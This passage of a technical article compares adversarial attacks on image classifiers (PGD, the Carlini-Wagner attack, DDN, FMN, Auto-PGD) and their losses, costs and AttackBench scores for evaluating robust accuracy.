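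| CIFAR-100 | MART | 24.67% | 21.15% |

On both datasets, MART is slightly ahead under cross-entropy but behind under the CW loss. An image should count as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under both attacks, so the CW-20 column is closer to the true robust accuracy.

A reader can usually tell from a paper's settings which attack it used. A budget and a step size indicate PGD with the CW loss. A search over c, or a table of mean distances, indicates the original CW attack. Some papers are still ambiguous. For example, Takahashi and colleagues ran CW under l_2 but also mention "PGD or CW with ε ≤ 8/255" as typical settings.

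### Cross-entropy or a logit difference?

The gradient of the cross-entropy, given earlier for any number of classes, can be rearranged as

$$\nabla_x L = (1-p_y)\Big(\sum_{i\ne y} w_i \nabla_x Z_i - \nabla_x Z_y\Big), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_y}$$

The weights $w_i$ sum to one. For an untargeted attack, the gradient that lowers the margin is $\nabla_x Z_j - \nabla_x Z_y$, where $j$ is the wrong class with the largest logit. The two gradients differ in length because of the factor $1 - p_y$, and they weight the other wrong classes differently.

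With only two classes, the single weight is 1, and both gradients point in the same direction. PGD's signed and normalised steps discard the gradient's length, so the two losses then give identical steps. The CW attack keeps the length because it adds the gradient of the loss to the gradient of the distance, so a tiny cross-entropy gradient causes more trouble in the CW attack than in PGD.

PGD's gradient goes wrong only because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ becomes exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. Code that computes $p_y - 1$ then gets zero, although the probabilities of the wrong classes are still large enough to store. The attack still raises the wrong logits, but its gradient no longer accounts for the true one. At much larger margins, as explained earlier, the whole gradient rounds to zero. Using a logit difference as the loss avoids both problems.

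With three or more classes, the gradients of the two losses can point in different directions even without any rounding. Suppose two wrong classes are tied, and their logits, measured relative to the true class's, have gradients of (1, 3) and (1, −3) for two pixels. Cross-entropy averages these to (1, 0). An l_2 step in that direction raises each wrong class by 1 per unit of distance, while a step towards either class alone raises it by 3.16. If the margin is 1, the attack that uses cross-entropy needs a perturbation of length 1, and the attack that uses the other loss needs 0.32. In a real attack with cross-entropy, a slight lead for one class would grow with each step, so the attack would probably settle on one class after wasting some steps.

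The logit difference has the opposite weakness. An attack that uses it moves toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if another would be easier to reach. Targeting each wrong class in turn avoids both weaknesses but multiplies the computation.

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, an April 2026 conference paper, Al-Najjar and Jelasity try to get most of that benefit from one untargeted run. They start Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and then switch to the difference of logits ratio (DLR), the margin-based loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The table gives robust accuracy for adversarially trained networks with the same architecture.

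| Dataset and budget | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞, 8/255 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞, 8/255 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.81% |
| House numbers (SVHN), l_∞, 8/255 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet, l_∞, 8/255 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 128/255 | 84.45% | 83.86% | 83.68% | 83.63% |

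Cross-entropy alone overestimates robust accuracy by three to six points in the l_∞ tests. The combined attack comes within 1.1 points of the targeted one in every test and takes an eighth to a fifth of the time. Using the losses in the opposite order works worse than using DLR alone. A more elaborate version that first pushes the image away from its tenth-ranked class lowers accuracy by at most another 0.4 points in these tests.

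This helps a surprising amount, given that the opening phase computes only one gradient on a deterministic network. Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss whenever it halves the step, which may explain part of the effect. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR is negative for a correctly classified image. If the program keeps the cross-entropy value from the opening phase, no correctly classified point can replace the starting point as the best, and the search returns there each time it halves the step. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't test this.

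Differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point in their results are noise. On CIFAR-10, combining the targeted attack with the cross-entropy attack left 67.31% accuracy, slightly more than the targeted attack alone, even though adding an attack to a fixed set of results can only lower accuracy.

### Which attack finds smaller perturbations?

Carlini and Wagner compared their l_∞ attack with iterative gradient sign, which is PGD without a random start. For iterative gradient sign, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack worked. Each cell gives the mean perturbation size, first for the CW attack and then for iterative gradient sign.

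| Dataset | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 / 0.0078 | 0.013 / 0.014 | 0.019 / 0.023 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.006 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.03 |

For ImageNet, the outer columns show an untargeted attack and an attack targeting the least likely class. The CW attack found smaller perturbations in seven cells, tied in one and did worse in one, so the paper's summary that its attacks are "never worse" is slightly too strong. Its advantage was largest for the hardest ImageNet targets, where the older attack needed changes three times as large and failed on 2% of images.

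The older attack was limited by its fixed step size of 1/256, or about 0.0039. Many of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet distances in the table are only one to four steps of that size, which leaves little room for fine adjustment. The attack also used cross-entropy loss and had no random starts. A modern PGD attack with smaller steps and a logit-based loss would probably narrow the gap.

For l_2, Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats. The CW attack found smaller perturbations, with a mean distance of 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 0.91. They didn't include an l_2 version of PGD, so these results don't show how the CW attack compares with PGD in that norm.

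Carlini and Wagner estimated that their l_2 and l_∞ attacks were about ten times slower than iterative gradient sign, but gave no exact times because only some of their programs ran many images in parallel. The difference looks larger when counted in gradients, because the l_2 attack computes 90,000 per image, enough for 4,500 runs of 20-step PGD. Most of those steps improve the result little, since Carlini and Wagner noted that in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps.

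### Faster ways to find the smallest perturbation

Much of the CW attack's computation goes into finding c. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, the 2019 paper that introduced DDN, found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no single value would suit every image.

DDN removes c from the problem. It keeps a current radius, which starts at 1, and repeats these steps:

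1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescale it to the current step length and add it to δ.
2. If the previous image fooled the network, shrink the radius by 5%. Otherwise, enlarge it by 5%.
3. Rescale δ so that its l_2 norm equals the radius, and clip the image to valid pixel values.

DDN returns the closest adversarial image it found. Cross-entropy causes less trouble in DDN than in the CW attack because DDN discards the gradient's length and changes the radius based on the predicted class, not the value of the loss.

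In the earlier linear example, the boundary is at a distance of 0.5. DDN's radius first grows to 1.05, then shrinks until it drops below 0.5 at the 16th step. After that, it alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Growing by 5% and then shrinking by 5% multiplies the radius by 0.9975, so the successful distances gradually decrease towards 0.5. By the 33rd step, the smallest is 0.5007. The CW attack needs several complete optimisations to find its threshold for c in the same example.

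In the paper's experiments, DDN ran for 100, 300 or 1,000 steps. On ImageNet, untargeted DDN found smaller perturbations than the CW attack and was over 200 times faster, taking under 10 minutes for 1,000 images compared with more than 35 hours. The CW implementation stopped rounds early when they no longer made progress, so it didn't have to run all 90,000 steps.

Later attacks extended this approach to other norms. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) also adjusts the radius during the search, and handles l_0, l_1, l_2 and l_∞. Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) keeps a weight similar to c but updates it during the search, so it doesn't have to restart for each value. In AttackBench, both attacks used about 1,000 gradients per image.

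### Ranking the attacks on equal terms

AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. They recorded the best perturbation each attack found, even if the implementation would have returned a worse one.

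Their score compares an attack's robust-accuracy curve with the curve obtained by taking the smallest distance that any attack found for each image:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, A is the area under a curve, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. The five images from earlier have smallest distances of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 20 pixel levels, and the clean accuracy on them is 80%, so $\varepsilon_0$ is 20 and $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 16. The area under the best curve is the mean distance, 6.6. If an attack finds distances of 0, 1, 4, 12 and 25, the last is capped at 20, so the area under its curve is 7.4 and its score is (16 − 7.4)/(16 − 6.6), or 91%. An attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores zero.

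The table gives some average scores for CIFAR-10. The attacks with a fixed budget used the search over ε described above.

| Norm | Attack | Designed for | Score | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 | DDN | Smallest perturbation | 92.9% | 278 |
| l_2 | Auto-PGD | Fixed budget | 92.9% | 709 |
| l_2 | FMN | Smallest perturbation | 90.8% | 275 |
| l_∞ | Auto-PGD, targeted | Fixed budget | 97.6% | 626 |
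| l_∞ | Auto-PGD | Fixed budget | 97.5% | 712 |
| l_∞ | PDPGD | Smallest perturbation | 90.8% | 285 |
| l_∞ | FGSM | Fixed budget | 62.9% | 8 |
| l_∞ | CW attack | Smallest perturbation | 62.5% | 2,314 |

Auto-PGD ties with DDN at finding small l_2 perturbations and beats PDPGD under l_∞, although it was designed for a fixed perturbation budget. The problem an attack was designed to solve is therefore a poor guide to how well it finds small perturbations, and the quality of its search matters more. Nearly all the best attacks normalise or project the gradient, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size.

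The l_∞ CW attack scored about the same as a single FGSM step repeated at different perturbation budgets, and took almost 300 times as long. It also found no adversarial example at any distance for 14% of images, which suggests that its search had not finished. Cinà and colleagues had shortened the attack to fit their limit on computation, and the implementations they tested use two backward passes per step when one would be enough. The attack is therefore a poor choice when computation is limited, but this test doesn't show how it would rank with its usual number of steps. The l_2 version is in neither the top five nor the bottom five on CIFAR-10.

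The choice of implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. Under l_1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in the popular library ART. ART ran five random starts by default instead of one, and used up the allowance before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, another library's Auto-PGD scored 97% under l_∞, compared with 39.1% for the original. That library used the DLR loss where the original used cross-entropy, but this may not explain the whole gap, since the same two implementations performed almost equally on CIFAR-10.

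In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) name DDN, PDPGD, Auto-PGD and the l_0 attack σ-zero as the strongest overall. They base this on the same AttackBench experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation. No attack scored 100% on average, so running several and keeping the closest adversarial example for each image gives a better estimate than any single attack.

### Adding noise to either attack

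Smoothed PGD doesn't belong to a separate family. Averaging gradients over noisy copies changes only how an attack estimates the gradient, so the same averaging works inside the CW attack. The objective becomes

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\delta+\eta)\big]$$

The distance term needs no sampling because its gradient is exactly 2δ. With 16 noisy copies per step, nine full rounds would require 1.44 million gradients per image, compared with 1,600 for a 100-step DDN attack with the same averaging.

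Noise also affects where the CW attack stops. In the linear example, the search without noise stops at the boundary for any c of at least 0.5. With noise, half of the copies at the boundary are still on the correct side and continue to push outwards. Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

$$r = c\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5-r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where r is the distance from the original image and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The search now reaches the boundary only when c is at least 1, and a larger c carries it farther. With σ = 0.05 and c = 10, it stops at 0.58 instead of 0.5. The search over c can correct most of this, provided the attack checks success on the image without noise.

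AttackBench includes PGD, Auto-PGD and the CW attack but no version that averages over input noise, so its rankings don't show whether smoothed PGD would beat the CW attack. The earlier experiments suggest that the answer depends on the model. If the loss is smooth, averaging adds little, and the comparison is effectively between ordinary PGD and the CW attack. If the loss is rough, the CW attack may have a small advantage over ordinary PGD because Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, which cancels some of the gradient fluctuations along its path. Smoothed PGD should cancel more of them because it samples in every direction around the image.

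### Which attack suits which question?

Auto-PGD with a targeted logit-based loss is the best single choice here for measuring robust accuracy at a fixed budget, and AutoAttack adds a random search for cases where gradient-based attacks fail. If only one untargeted run is possible, it should start with cross-entropy and switch to DLR. PGD with cross-entropy remains useful for adversarial training, where speed matters more than finding the last few adversarial examples.

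DDN is fast and accurate under l_2 for finding the distance to the nearest adversarial example or computing a curve over all budgets. Under l_∞, Auto-PGD with a search over ε finds smaller perturbations than PDPGD but takes more than twice as long. The original CW attack is still useful for reproducing older results and, with a high κ, for making examples that transfer to other models.

Either attack may need gradients averaged over input noise if the loss is rough. For a randomized model, the smallest perturbation that succeeds is well defined only once the evaluator decides how often the model must be wrong, because a perturbation that causes errors half the time can be much smaller than one that causes them 99% of the time.
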